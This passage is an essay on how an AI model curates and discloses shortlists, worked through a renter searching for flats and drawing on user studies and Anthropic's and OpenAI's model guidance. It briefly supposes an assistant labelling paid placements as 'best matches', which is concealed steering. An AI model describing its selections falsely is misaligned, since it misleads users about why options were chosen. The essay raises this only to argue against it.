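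An assistant can therefore answer the objection by disclosing the filter and providing the full list on request. It might write, "I've shown four of the thirty flats I found. I left out those without a lift. You can see all thirty if you like." The renter can then reject the rule, change it or check what it excluded. If she keeps the rule, the filter serves a purpose she shares, and the assistant has saved her an evening of searching without hiding any decisions from her.

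People seem to value seeing the alternatives to what an assistant selected. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) describes an interface that showed users the alternatives to an AI agent's decisions. Five participants said that seeing alternatives gave them a greater sense of agency, and one wanted the agent to mark its recommendation but keep the other options visible in case they disagreed. Participants rarely thought of alternatives on their own, which is a reason to show at least a few. *SwitchTube* (2026) studied an app for watching YouTube and found that people felt less agency when they couldn't turn off recommendations. The version that let them switch between modes got the highest ratings for both agency and satisfaction, although its lead on agency over a version designed for focused viewing could have been due to chance.

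A link to the full list of flats doesn't make every selection acceptable. If defaults are at all powerful, most people will never click on it, so they are unlikely to choose the other flats. The assistant also has to give the true reason for the filter. If a landlord has paid for the top position, "best matches for you" is a false description even if every other flat is one click away.

The reply also fails where disclosure would do the harm. If an assistant tells a patient that it has left out assisted dying for his own good, it has raised the subject. The best it can do is disclose a general policy beforehand, for example that it answers questions about assisted dying but doesn't bring it up. That tells him what kind of option the assistant may leave out without making him a particular offer he would have to refuse.

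A filter is easier to justify when the user has asked for it. A renter who knows a roof terrace would tempt her to overspend can tell the assistant to hide anything above £1,400 a month, much as the Philippine savers asked a bank to lock up their money. If she later asks to see the expensive flats, the assistant can remind her of her earlier request and then show them. The money is hers, and the assistant has no good way to tell which request reflects her better judgement.

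### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. It tells Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own life and purview. Claude may voice concerns about an instruction but should ordinarily then follow it. On long tasks, the constitution warns that stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time, and suggests that Claude ask a question while continuing to work, or make choices that are clear and reversible. It says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

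The September 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that an assistant must not steer users to pursue its own agenda, and it counts concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. When a request is ambiguous, the assistant should weigh the consequences of guessing wrong against the burden of asking the user a question. An agent working on a longer task should stay within the scope it has agreed with the user, and check before going beyond it.

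Both documents are consistent with disclosing filters and asking only when it matters. They are far more specific about risky actions than about shortlists, so a model could follow either while showing the renter three flats or thirty. They also describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a model may not always behave that way.

### Thirty flats on one screen

Suppose the renter writes: "Find me a flat near the station for up to £1,400 a month." The assistant finds thirty.

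The assistant should first ask about any requirement that it can't infer and that would rule out many of the flats, such as step-free access, since eighteen of the thirty have stairs. If she has already mentioned her wheelchair, it should use that instead of asking. It can ask in the same message when she needs to move, since she will know the answer and a wrong date makes a flat useless. It shouldn't ask whether she prefers wooden floors, which she can judge more easily from the photographs.

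Suppose a renter needs step-free access, which leaves twelve flats. The assistant shows her four, marks the one it recommends and gives a one-line reason, such as "nearest to the station, and the lift was replaced last year." The other three each differ from it in a way she hasn't mentioned. One is quieter, one is cheaper and one has a second bedroom. The assistant may learn more about what she wants from her reaction to these than from another round of questions. Each entry gives the rent, the journey time and the main drawback, and she can open it for the other details.

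The assistant puts the remaining eight flats behind a link. Two of them are in the same building as the recommended flat and almost identical to it, so the assistant adds only the note "two similar flats available". A second link leads to the eighteen with stairs, in case she is also looking for a friend or thinks a landlord might install a ramp. The assistant labels each link with the rule it used to put flats there.

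It is harder to decide whether to show a flat at £1,420 with an unusually good lift, because some people who give a limit of £1,400 mean it exactly and others mean it roughly. The assistant can ask once whether the limit is firm. If the renter says it is, the assistant should stop mentioning flats above it, because each reminder makes her resist the same temptation again.

An assistant should leave some options out unless the user asks. Suppose a woman is looking for a flat, and the assistant knows that she lives near the station so that she can cook for her father every evening. It could work out that she would have far more flats to choose from if he moved into a care home. If it says so unprompted, she has to explain, at least to herself, why she isn't doing it. If she asks how to widen her search, or says that she can no longer manage the cooking, the assistant should discuss care homes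 openly, along with help at home.

A renter may be glad to know about a flat next door to her mother, and the flat puts pressure on her only if her mother hears of it too. So the assistant can show her the flat, but it shouldn't share the list with her mother, even if a shared calendar makes this easy.

If the renter doesn't reply, the assistant can keep searching and draft messages to landlords, since she can discard the results and drafts without loss. It shouldn't sign anything or pay a deposit. Booking viewings falls between the two. She might authorise it to book any viewing after six on a weekday for the flats she has picked, but a standing instruction to book all twelve would fill her evenings and take appointments that other renters need.

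Trouble is most likely when a letting agent says that the recommended flat will go to someone else at five o'clock and the renter is in a meeting. The assistant should have asked her in advance what to do, while she had time to think. If she authorised a refundable holding fee of up to £100, it can pay it. If she gave no instruction, it should send her one short message and let the flat go if she doesn't reply. She may lose a good flat, but she won't be committed to a home she has never seen.

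She might also reply, "Just pick one for me." The assistant should then name one flat. It can leave the other eleven behind the link and arrange a viewing, where she can still turn the flat down.
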